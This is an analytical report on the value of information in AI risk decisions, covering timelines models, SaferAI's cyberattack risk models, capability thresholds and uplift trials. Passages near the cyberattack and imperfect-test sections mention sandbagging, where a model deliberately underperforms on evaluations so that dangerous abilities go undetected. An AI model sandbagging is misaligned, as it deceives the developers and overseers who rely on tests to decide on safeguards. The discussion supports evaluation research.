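In the AI Futures Model, the forecast depends heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon takes as long as the one before. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, thinks doublings will get faster. When he assumed a constant pace and kept his other settings, the Automated Coder arrived in 2034, five years later than with faster doublings. With constant doublings about every four months, the recent pace, it arrived in 2030. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa writes that the parameter behind this assumption could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

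The AI Futures Project has since reduced its dependence on that parameter. In August 2026 it added two other ways of estimating how capable an Automated Coder must be, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods gave similar dates. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the same people chose the inputs for each method and acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

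Changes to the model have moved the date as much as changes to its inputs. When the group replaced its April 2025 model that December, the forecast date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031 at median settings. The group attributes about one of those five years to new parameter estimates, two to a smaller effect of AI on research before that milestone, one to slower growth in compute and staff, and one to counting the compute that experiments need.

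Kwa's own model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Its core is two equations:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\, S^{1-\beta} \qquad\qquad f = \sigma\big(v\,(\ln(CS) - \ln E)\big)$$

*S* is software efficiency, *C* is compute, *L* is human labour and *f* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Humans work only on the remaining tasks, so automating half the tasks doubles the labour on each of the others. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute, and β sets how quickly improvements become harder to find. In the second equation, σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, *E* is the effective compute at which AI automates half the tasks, and *v* is how quickly extra capability turns into automation.

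When Kwa draws all the inputs at random from their ranges, the median date for 99% automation is mid-2032. To test sensitivity, he fixes one input at a series of values, draws the others at random, and records the median date. The inputs that delay the date most are β and 1/*v* (the slowness of automation). The median passes 2036 only if 1/*v* is above 3.6, the value at which raising automation from 50% to 73% takes a 37-fold gain in efficiency. Setting β to 0.9, near the top of its range, gives a median of 2034. The relative importance of labour and compute makes little difference, because both are growing quickly.

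This procedure is close to an EVPPI calculation, but Kwa records a date for each value of the input, while EVPPI would need the net benefit of the best option. The difference affects the ranking. Suppose a funder's choice depends on whether 99% automation is more likely than not before 2036. Learning that β is 0.9 would not change her choice, but learning that 1/*v* is 4 would. If her cut-off were the start of 2033, only months after the median date, much smaller surprises in either input could change her choice. None of these models' sensitivity analyses includes such a cut-off, because they rank inputs by their effect on a date, not on a choice.

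### A quick programme or a slow one

A second invented example shows the value of knowing when AI will arrive. A funder can pay for one of two safety programmes. The quick one yields 3 if AI arrives within ten years and 1 if it arrives later. The slow one, which might train new researchers before tackling the problem, yields 1 if AI arrives early and 4 if it arrives late. If *p* is the probability of early arrival, the quick programme yields 1 + 2*p* on average and the slow one 4 − 3*p*. A funder who knew the date would always pick the better programme and get 4 − *p* on average.

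| Probability of early arrival | Quick programme | Slow programme | Choice with the date known | EVPPI of the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 1.75 | 3.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 0.3 |

The EVPPI reaches its maximum of 1.2 when the programmes have the same expected value. If the probability of early arrival is 0.9, the funder will choose the quick programme, and knowing the date would help her only in the one case in ten where AI arrives late.

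Forecasting becomes less valuable as forecasts converge on an answer, partly because it takes stronger evidence to change the funder's choice. If the probability of early arrival is 0.9, a study can make the funder switch only if its result is at least six times as likely when AI arrives late as when it arrives early. At 0.65, a factor of about 1.24 is enough.

But convergence here means growing confidence in one answer, not agreement among forecasters. If every forecaster agreed that early arrival had a probability of 0.6, knowing the date would still be as valuable as it can be. Evidence for shorter timelines can also raise the value of forecasting before lowering it. A funder whose probability of early arrival rises from 0.3 to 0.6 has twice as much to gain from knowing the date.

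Some forecasters now expect AI to match human experts by about 2030, while others have medians near 2040. Suppose the first group gives a 90% chance of arrival within ten years, the second gives 40%, and the funder thinks each group is equally likely to be right. Her probability is then 65%, so she chooses the quick programme. Knowing the date would be worth 1.05 to her. Learning only which group is right would be worth 0.5, because there is a 50% chance that it is the second group, in which case she would switch to the slow programme and gain 1.0.

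The same dispute could be irrelevant if "early" were defined differently. If it meant within three years, the first group might say 40% and the second 10%. Both would then choose the slow programme, so settling the dispute would be worth nothing. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project made a similar point in the discussion of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), when a reader asked why his forecasts and Kokotajlo's had not drawn closer together. He replied that medians one day and ten days away would have very similar implications for action despite the tenfold ratio. He also thought a one-year gap matters more when AI is one year away than when it is ten years away.

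### Work that pays off soon or later

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compares a little extra safety work for a world where human-level AI comes "soon", within 20 years, with work for a world where it comes "later", in the 50 years after that. Almost everyone at the time thought that later was more likely. His argument for working on the soon case anyway is that fewer people will ever get the chance to do so. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he expects the chance of solving it to grow roughly with the logarithm of the total work on it, so an extra unit of work adds less as the total grows. The ratio of the two values is

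$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)} = \frac{p(S)}{p(L)} \times \frac{n(S)}{n(L)} \times \frac{r(L)}{r(S)}$$

where *S* is the soon case and *L* the later one. *p* is the probability of each case, *n* is how relevant today's work would be, and *r* is the total work that the problem will receive before it needs a solution. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median estimates of 0.22, 1.5 and 10 for the three ratios. Their product is 3.3, so extra work on the soon case is about three times as valuable.

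That version assumes that work today has no effect on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt's second model makes the opposite extreme assumption, that raising the total work done so far by 1% keeps the total 1% higher permanently. The value ratio then depends only on the probabilities and on how much work each problem has already received. The medians are 0.22 and 3, and their product is 0.66, so work on the later case is about 1.5 times as valuable. He expects the truth to lie between the two models.

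He also suggests that better estimates of the inputs could have strategic value, because replacing one person's answers with another's might reverse the conclusion. Another rough illustration varies one input at a time and holds the others at their medians. In the first model, the soon case is preferred at every estimate of the timing ratio, from 0.17 to 1.7, and at every estimate of relevance. Only the lowest estimate of the work ratio, 1.4, reverses the choice. In the second model, a high estimate of either timing or past work reverses it. Better probabilities for the date would therefore have mattered mainly to people who thought their work would attract more work. An exact EVPPI would use averages instead of medians, which could change the result in the closer cases.

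Work aimed at the soon case is better in the first model if that case has more than about a 6% share of the probability, and in the second if it has more than 25%. The soon period in Cotton-Barratt's paper ends in 2035, and many current forecasts give human-level AI by then a probability well over 25%. If the other estimates still held, work aimed at the soon case would be better in both models, and further research on the date would be unlikely to change that. But AI safety research has grown for 11 years since those estimates were made, so they would need to be updated.

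### What the evidence from late 2026 could change

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that, in METR's latest results, time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

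An extrapolation shows which doubts about these figures would most change a forecast date. It assumes, for illustration, that AI could do expert work once its horizon reached 2,000 hours, or one working year. At the current pace METR reports, that would take about 22 months. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change in assumption | Delay |
|---|---|
| The doubling time is 10% longer | 2 months |
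| The true horizon today is 2.3 times shorter | 4 months |
| The horizon on real work is 33 times shorter | 18 months |
| The doubling time is twice as long | 22 months |
| AI needs a horizon of 100 working years, not one | 24 months |

The first two changes come from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data. Doubling times moved by less than 10% under every variation tried, but a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) is the source of the factor of 33, which comes from comparing extrapolated horizons with OpenAI's data on internal tasks at an 80% success rate. Naam also finds that the horizon on OpenAI's real work is growing much more slowly than the extrapolations imply, which would matter more than the gap itself. The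 last row reflects Kokotajlo's doubt about whether a horizon of one month would be enough or AI would need one of 100 years.

More precise measurement of the existing trend would therefore change the date by only a few months. Research on whether gains on checkable tasks carry over to messy work, or on what horizon AI would need, could change it by years. No single row changes the date enough to push arrival past ten years, the threshold for choosing between the quick and slow programmes. The last four changes together would, putting arrival about eleven and a half years away. Here too, valuing questions one at a time could miss the value of answering several.

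Recent evidence also covers how much AI already speeds up its own development. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used confidential information from the company to estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from this that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

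All of these forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. Kokotajlo, whose earlier forecast was the soonest, had given an even chance of one before 2029. The change makes little difference to a funder with a ten-year boundary, because the quick programme was already the better choice under that earlier forecast. It matters much more for a decision about the next year. Lifland and colleagues now call it "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow development of the most advanced AI.

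Some of the most useful information about timelines already exists but is secret. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. An outside funder or government might spend less getting access to such evidence than commissioning new forecasts. But access would not settle when advanced AI will arrive, because METR and Anthropic researchers who saw the evidence were still very uncertain how to interpret it.

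### Information that arrives after the choice

Learning when advanced AI will arrive is worth nothing if the funder has already spent her money and can't redirect it. She could postpone the decision until she knows, but she would lose whatever the programmes would have achieved in the meantime.

Suppose the answer takes two years to arrive. If AI arrives early, a quick programme that starts two years late yields 2 instead of 3. The other payoffs stay the same. At even odds, a funder who waits gets 2 or 4, an average of 3.0, compared with 2.5 if she starts the slow programme now. Waiting gains her 0.5, half the date's EVPPI. If the delay cut the quick programme's payoff to 1 when AI arrives early, waiting would gain her nothing.

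If the probability of early arrival is 0.9, starting the quick programme now is worth 2.8, while waiting for the same answer is worth 2.2. Waiting for confirmation loses more value as early arrival becomes more likely.

A funder may not have to choose between acting and learning. If she can start the quick programme now and switch to the slow one after two years, she gets 3 if AI arrives early and 4 if it arrives late, minus whatever she spent on the programme she abandoned. She should therefore start with the work that delay would harm most.

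Forecasts may also fail to improve. A forecaster at the AI Futures Project was asked whether another year of data would reduce the uncertainty about when the Automated Coder will arrive. He or she replied that it should on average, but that uncertainty could easily grow, because the plausible dates would spread over more years if AI seemed further away. Measurement is also getting harder. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a model whose time horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Kokotajlo expects the cost of building and timing longer tasks to grow exponentially, and worried in December 2025 that METR might give up measuring horizons by 2027.

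### Do forecasts change what anyone does?

One reason to research timelines is that people already act on beliefs about when advanced AI will arrive. Anyone who starts a five-year research programme is betting that AI won't make it irrelevant before it ends. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* compares timeline models to the war games that armed forces use. Neither can predict the future precisely, but the group argues that using them leaves decision-makers better prepared.

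A government choosing between a simple rule that takes effect in one year and a thorough one that takes effect in four should consider the chance that advanced AI arrives between those dates. Whether the median forecast is 2040 or 2050 would hardly matter for that choice, but it might matter for deciding how long to train inspectors or fund a new institute.

The same response to titotal, a critic of the group's earlier model, also gives a reason not to spend much on forecasts. It recommends plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty about AI, including the possibility that AI arrives soon. The better such a plan works across all dates, the less a funder gains from knowing the date. Suppose a third programme yields 2.5 if AI arrives early and 3.5 if it arrives late. At even odds, it averages 3.0 and beats both of the others, and the EVPPI of the date falls from 1.0 to 0.5. Some funders could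 do better by funding research into more robust programmes than research into dates.

Forecasts have also been too unstable to follow closely. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* reports that short timelines were popular in early 2025, scepticism followed later that year, and in early 2026 many experts predicted an imminent intelligence explosion. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months. A funder who redirected a programme after each change could have spent more on switching than she gained.

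People may also resist acting on a forecast they believe. Cotton-Barratt points out that if AI has a 1% chance of coming soon, preparing for it will look foolish in hindsight in most of the other 99% of cases. He suspects that this discourages people from doing such work even when it's worthwhile. A forecast that raised the probability from 1% to 5% could therefore be worthless to someone too afraid of embarrassment to act on it, even if it could be very valuable to someone without that fear.

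A government's own policies can change when advanced AI arrives, which complicates its use of forecasts. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if AI progressed as fast as is technically feasible. That is the right forecast for judging whether a slowdown is necessary. To decide whether to impose one, a government would also need to know how much delay each policy would bring and what safety researchers could do with the extra time.

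## Capability thresholds in models of AI-enabled cyberattack

A developer about to release an AI system needs to know whether the system has already reached the level of ability at which the developer's own safety rules require stronger safeguards, rather than when a given level will arrive. In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, whose nine models link AI test scores to the yearly damage from cyberattacks. SaferAI ranked the models' inputs in two ways, but neither ranking is based on EVPPI.

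### How the models count risk

Each model covers one combination of attacker, target and type of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The expected yearly loss is a product of four factors:

$$R = N \times a \times p \times D$$

Here *N* is the number of attackers, *a* is the number of attempts each makes per year, *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *D* is the damage from a success. With invented numbers, 100 attackers who each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $200,000 of damage per success would cause an expected loss of $20 million a year.

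SaferAI estimates the factors at three levels of AI capability: no useful AI, the best AI as of October 2025, and AI that can solve every task in Cybench and BountyBench, two public tests of hacking ability. In October 2025, the leading systems solved 55% of the Cybench tasks and 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the middle level no longer represents the best AI.

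In seven of the nine models, the expected loss is higher with the AI available in October 2025 than without AI, and the increase is largest for phishing. The expected loss is lower in the other two, which cover espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. SaferAI advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

### Where the estimates came from

The estimates without AI come from incident data and case studies, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each model. To estimate the effect of AI, nine experts worked on a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. They gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. Then they discussed their answers and revised them. Each expert had to make 50 such estimates, one for each of ten quantities at each of five levels of test difficulty.

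That was too slow to repeat for every one, so SaferAI had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds and supply the estimates for the other eight scenarios. SaferAI fitted a probability distribution to each answer. The simulation picks one expert at random, draws every factor from that expert's distributions, multiplies the draws together, and repeats the process.

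In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied, so if two factors are each 70% lower, their product is about one-eleventh as large. The human experts expected a much larger increase in total risk from AI than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

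Neither the human experts nor the simulated experts are an obvious standard for judging the other group. One human expert gave a value for attackers with AI that was a third of the value without it, apparently overlooking the baseline. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less risk from an AI that could solve harder tasks.

The gap between the two groups' estimates could matter more to a funder than any single factor. Suppose a $50 million defence would remove a tenth of the yearly loss, which is $1 billion if the human experts are right and $100 million if the simulated experts are. At even odds, the defence would prevent $55 million in losses on average, so she would buy it. If she first learned that the simulated experts were right, she would not buy it, saving $50 million but forgoing $10 million in prevented losses, a net gain of $40 million. Since there is a one-in-two chance of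 this, learning which group is right is worth $20 million to her.

### Shapley attribution

SaferAI's first ranking shows how much each factor contributes to AI's effect on the risk. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. The analyst starts with every factor at its value without AI, switches the factors one at a time to their values with AI, and records how much each switch changes the logarithm of the total risk. A factor's Shapley value is the average change from switching it, taken over all possible orders of switching the four factors.

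Because the factors multiply each other, the order makes no difference. If $B_i$ is the mean of factor *i* without AI and $U_i$ its mean with AI, then

$$\phi_i = \ln\frac{U_i}{B_i} \qquad\qquad \text{share}_i = 100 \times \frac{\phi_i}{\sum_j |\phi_j|}$$

For example, suppose AI doubles the number of attackers, leaves the number of attempts per attacker unchanged, raises each attempt's chance of success by half and raises the damage per successful attack by a tenth. The total risk becomes 3.3 times as large. The number of attackers is credited with 58% of the increase, the chance of success with 34%, damage with 8% and attempts with none.

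No factor dominated across the nine scenarios. A factor that was crucial in one model could be insignificant in another, or have a negative share because AI lowered it. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

Some of the negative shares may come from the width of the ranges the simulated experts gave. SaferAI computes the mean of a quantity as one-sixth of the lowest value, plus four-sixths of the best guess, plus one-sixth of the highest value. A best guess of 10 in a range from 1 to 100 has a mean of 23.5, but the same best guess in a range from 5 to 20 has a mean of 10.8. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges for attackers with AI than the baseline had, so a factor could fall by half without any change in the best guess. SaferAI acknowledges this effect and also reports that the simulated experts predicted AI tools would hinder some skilled attackers.

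Shapley shares can help a defender see where AI is making attacks worse, but they don't measure uncertainty, because they depend only on the means. The number of attackers could have the largest share even if everyone were certain that AI had doubled it, and there would then be nothing to gain by studying it.

### Borgonovo's delta

The second ranking does measure uncertainty. Borgonovo's delta, named after the decision scientist Emanuele Borgonovo, measures how far the probability distribution of the total risk would shift, on average, if one factor became known:

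$$\delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{X_i}\left\{\int \left|f_Y(y) - f_{Y \mid X_i}(y)\right| dy\right\}$$

The two curves inside the integral are the densities of total risk *Y* before and after learning factor $X_i$. Half the area between them is 0 if they coincide and 1 if they don't overlap.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports that all four factors contribute similarly to the uncertainty and that knowing any one of them would leave much of it. The sampling method may partly explain the similarity. The simulation takes all its factors from one expert at a time, so learning one factor gives a clue about which expert supplied it, and therefore about the other three, which tends to make the deltas more alike.

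Delta, like variance, does not depend on the point at which a decision changes. In the three-input example, the delta of the programme's net benefit is 0.5 for timing and 0.25 each for ability and effectiveness at every price, including a price of 4, where all three EVPPIs are zero.

### Adding a decision to the cyberattack models

SaferAI's models, like Carlsmith's, include no decision options. To calculate an EVPPI, an analyst would have to add some, with their costs and their effects on the four factors. The models hold defences fixed and assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities. SaferAI suggests multiplying by the chance that an attacker gets past the AI's safeguards, and that probability would be a natural place to represent a developer's choice.

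An invented example shows how much the options matter. Suppose the number of successful attacks next year is equally likely to be 500 or 1,500, and the damage per attack is independently equally likely to be $100,000 or $300,000. Both factors have a delta of 0.25 and explain the same share of the variance. A government is considering one of three measures, each costing $40 million with an expected benefit of $50 million.

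| Measure | EVPPI of the number of attacks | EVPPI of the damage per attack |
|---|---|---|
| Removes a quarter of all losses | $7.5 million | $7.5 million |
| Saves $50,000 on every attack | $7.5 million | 0 |
| Prevents 250 attacks, however many there are | 0 | $7.5 million |

A service that saves a fixed sum per attack is worth more when there are more attacks, regardless of the total damage per attack. For a police operation that stops a fixed number of attacks, the damage per attack matters and the number of attacks does not. Researching one factor can therefore be worth nothing even if all factors contribute equally to uncertainty.

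If a measure removes a fixed share of the loss, the ratio rule from Carlsmith's model applies here too. But unlike probabilities, the number of attackers and the damage have no upper limit, so learning that either is larger than expected could justify a defence that looks far too expensive today.

### Can the models direct evaluation effort?

SaferAI's companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, argues that such models can direct evaluation effort to the experiments with the highest value of information, by which it means the largest effect on uncertainty. According to the paper, estimates of quantities will probably need attention first, because they have no upper bound.

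The results support this only in part. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the AI test tasks got harder. But delta, the measure SaferAI applied to all nine scenarios, gives an evaluator who wants to reduce uncertainty about the total little reason to start with one factor rather than another.

An AI's performance on hacking tasks is fairly direct evidence about whether an attack would succeed. It is much weaker evidence about the most disputed inputs, which are how many people would attack and how much damage they would do, so a better benchmark might not resolve the largest disagreements. Crime statistics or interviews with investigators could be more useful, though SaferAI notes that good data on attackers are rare.

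The companion paper also describes a source of uncertainty missing from both rankings. Evaluators may underestimate what an AI system can do, either because they fail to elicit its best performance or because it deliberately underperforms (sandbagging). The paper predicts that this possibility, if modelled explicitly, would dominate every other parameter because it would affect all the risk models at once. This makes it a plausible candidate for research, though it was identified by considering what the models leave out.

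### A threshold as a switch

Developers' safety frameworks mostly use rules of the form "if a system can do this, apply these safeguards". Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, object that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not a measure of risk. Treating it as an input is convenient for a value-of-information calculation, because whether the system has crossed the threshold becomes an uncertain input with two possible values, and the required action depends on which is true.

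Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that Anthropic's trials of how much its models helped novices with bioweapons-related tasks contributed to its decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

Let *q* be the probability that a system has crossed the threshold, *c* the cost of the safeguards and *H* the harm they would prevent if it has. Without a test, a developer who counts all the costs applies the safeguards if *qH* is greater than *c*. With perfect knowledge, it would apply them only when needed. The difference is

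$$\text{EVPPI} = \min(qH,\; c) - qc$$

Suppose the safeguards cost 10 and would prevent a harm of 100. The table assumes that the developer's estimate of the system's ability has a normally distributed error, and it measures the distance to the threshold in standard deviations of that error.

| Best estimate of ability | Probability of having crossed | Choice without a test | EVPPI |
|---|---|---|---|
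| 3 below the threshold | 0.1% | No safeguards | 0.1 |
| 2 below | 2.3% | No safeguards | 2.0 |
| 1.3 below | 10% | Either | 9.0 |
| At the threshold | 50% | Safeguards | 5.0 |
| 1 above | 84% | Safeguards | 1.6 |
| 2 above | 98% | Safeguards | 0.2 |

Knowing whether the system has crossed the threshold is worth much more near the threshold than far from it, and most of all somewhat below it, where the developer is 90% sure that the system has not crossed. The loss from missing a dangerous ability is nine times the loss from applying safeguards needlessly, so at a 10% chance of crossing, applying safeguards and going without them have equal expected losses. A developer that waited until its best estimate reached the threshold before paying for a careful test would test after the point when the result was most valuable.

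The calculation assumes that harm jumps at the threshold, but harm probably rises gradually and only the required action changes abruptly. An error close to the threshold then matters little. Suppose instead that the harm is 10 at the threshold and rises by 1 for each point of ability, and that the developer's estimate has a standard deviation of 3 points. The EVPPI is then 1.2 if the estimate is at the threshold and 0.03 if it is 6 points below. The value is still highest close to the threshold, but it is much smaller than with a jump in harm, and it shrinks as the developer's estimate becomes more precise.

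### What an imperfect test is worth

No real test shows with certainty whether a system has crossed a threshold, so the case for funding a test depends on its expected value of sample information (EVSI). In the three-input example, perfect knowledge of A, whether systems will cross a dangerous threshold, is worth 0.35 to the funder. Suppose a test of A is right 80% of the time, whether or not systems will cross the threshold.

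If the test indicates that systems will cross the threshold, she pays for the programme, as she had planned. If it indicates that they won't, the probability that they will falls to 20%, and the expected chance of catastrophe given arrival falls from 11% to 5.6%. The programme's expected net benefit is then 100 × 0.5 × 0.056 × 0.30 − 1 = −0.16. She therefore declines it and avoids an expected loss of 0.16. This result has a probability of one half, so the test is worth 0.08.

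Suppose a forecast of T, whether advanced AI will arrive within ten years, is right 60% of the time. If it predicts late arrival, the probability of early arrival falls from 50% to 40%, and the programme's expected net benefit is still positive, at 100 × 0.4 × 0.11 × 0.30 − 1 = 0.32. She would fund the programme whatever the forecast, so the forecast is worth nothing to her.

Timing has the higher EVPPI, at 0.50, but the test of ability is the better choice, only because it is more accurate than the study of timing. The table of EVSIs shows the effect of this difference.

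| Accuracy of the study | T, timing | A, ability | E, effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.005 |
| 90% | 0.335 | 0.215 | 0.115 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.225 |

At equal accuracy, a forecast of T is still worth more than a test of A. The forecast would have to be right about 75% of the time to match the 80% test of A. An EVPPI ranking thus shows which question would be most valuable to answer, but a funder still has to ask how well anyone can answer it. The table also shows that weak studies are often worth exactly nothing, because their results can't change her decision.

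The value of a test depends on the kind of errors it makes as well as the rate. If all the mistakes in the 80% test are false alarms, it detects every system that will cross the threshold but also flags 40% of those that won't. It is then worth 0.21, because a reassuring result is always right. If all its mistakes are misses, it is worth nothing, because the funder would still pay for the programme after a reassuring result in case the test had missed the dangerous ability. Sandbagging and poor evaluation both produce misses, so they can make a test that looks fairly accurate worthless to a funder who is already taking precautions.

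### Trials of how much AI helps novices

The most direct evidence about many misuse thresholds comes from giving some people access to AI and comparing their performance with that of people without it. Researchers call the difference uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines it as a change in human capability or performance attributable to AI access.

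*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI assistance in a physical biology laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models for eight weeks of tasks related to producing viruses. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks. The AI group did better on most of the individual tasks and got further through the intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

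Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect on biology problems that people solve at a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, and they outscored experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The AI models often did better alone than novices did using them, so people who learn to use them well may gain more.

Both studies used AI from around mid-2025, so the difference probably comes more from the tasks than from the models. Handling cells and equipment takes practical skill that chatting with an AI may not provide. If a developer's threshold concerns physical laboratory work, a computer-based test is not an accurate measure of it, however many people took part.

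There is much less evidence on novices in cybersecurity. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) follows one IT professional new to hacking competitions. It suggests that AI can help a beginner with strategy early on, but a single case can't show how many people would cross a capability threshold.

The companion methodology paper describes uplift studies as among the most comprehensive forms of evidence, but expensive and soon out of date. The trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. Results that arrive after a system's release come too late to inform it, but they can still show how far benchmark scores translate into practical ability, which would help with later systems.

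### Has anyone valued such a trial in advance?

Two reports from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, come close. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) defines capability thresholds as the results of hypothetical trials and estimates how much crossing them would raise the risk. In his main scenario, AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. He estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to about 1%. That is 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which he values at about $100 billion.

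Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave broadly similar medians, with very wide ranges. The $100 billion figure depends on both the trial result and Righetti's assumption that easier success would double the share of graduates willing to try. He considers willingness one of the inputs with the weakest evidence. Willingness also multiplies the effect of ability, which is another reason to value inputs together.

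Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters to suppose that a study had found that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop the most powerful kind of software exploit. The paper's risk model implies that this capability would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm, a program that spreads by itself between computers. Halstead and Righetti also asked both groups how much two release policies would reduce the risk and when AI would reach this level. The median expert answered 2031 and the median superforecaster 2029, but Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look too late.

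Both reports estimate the value of a positive result, but neither appears to estimate the value of the study that might produce it. That would also require the probability of a positive result, the cost of the safeguards and the accuracy of the study. Halstead and Righetti already have several of these inputs, since their survey covers both policies and dates. The main missing input is the cost of the policies.

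A rough example using Righetti's figure shows what such a calculation could add. Suppose that safeguards would cost $5 billion a year and prevent half of the $100 billion in harm, and that a system either crosses his threshold or gives no uplift. A trial the size of Hong and colleagues' could count the threshold as crossed if the AI group's success rate was more than five percentage points above that of the group without AI. If the success rate without AI is 6.6% and chance variation is the only source of error, such a trial would be right about 85% of the time. The values below are for one year.

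| Probability of having crossed, before the trial | EVPPI | EVSI of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.45 billion | 0 |
| 5% | $2.25 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 10% | $4.5 billion | $3.2 billion |
| 25% | $3.75 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 50% | $2.5 billion | 0 |

The trial has value only if the initial probability is between about 2% and 39%. Below that range, a positive result would be too likely to be a false alarm to justify safeguards. Above it, even a negative result would not be reassuring enough to go without them. Within the range, the trial could be well worth its cost. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial had about 24,000 hours of laboratory time in total, so even at $1,000 an hour, a repeat would cost $24 million.

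That trial is also more informative about a ten-point threshold than its headline interval suggests. Hong and colleagues' 95% interval for the ratio of completion rates is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62, but a standard calculation from the same counts puts the difference in those rates between 10 percentage points lower with AI and 7 points higher. An uplift of ten points was therefore unlikely for those tasks and models. An uplift of five points was still possible, so a developer with a lower threshold would have needed a larger trial.

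## When the form of the model is in doubt

Trials and forecasts can correct the numbers in a risk model, but they seldom reveal that the model combines those numbers wrongly. Froolow, who wrote *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, thinks people who study AI risk work hard on their inputs but rarely question how the inputs fit together. To show how much this could matter, he built a second model and gave it the same survey answers as a conventional model.

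### A race between alignment and catastrophe

Multiplying Carlsmith's six steps gives the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, but it takes no account of whether something else happens first. Froolow's second model is a race with three runners:

- a catastrophe caused by AI that humans have lost control of, which follows Carlsmith's steps
- a solution to alignment so complete that it removes this risk for good
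- any other disaster, such as an asteroid impact, a pandemic, a permanent totalitarian government or the deliberate use of AI for mass killing

The outcome depends on which event comes first. The simulation runs thousands of times, holding the probability of each step at the average survey answer and drawing the dates at random from individual answers. The resulting risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is 6.7%, compared with 9.8% when the same answers go into a model without dates.

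About a fifth of the respondents expected a solution to alignment before a catastrophe. A model that used only the median answers would miss this possibility, because the medians put a catastrophe between 2054 and 2057 and a solution in 2060, just too late. For example, suppose a catastrophe will come in either 2045 or 2065 and a solution in either 2050 or 2070, with all four combinations equally likely. The solution is five years late on average, but it comes first in one case out of four, which cuts the risk by a quarter.

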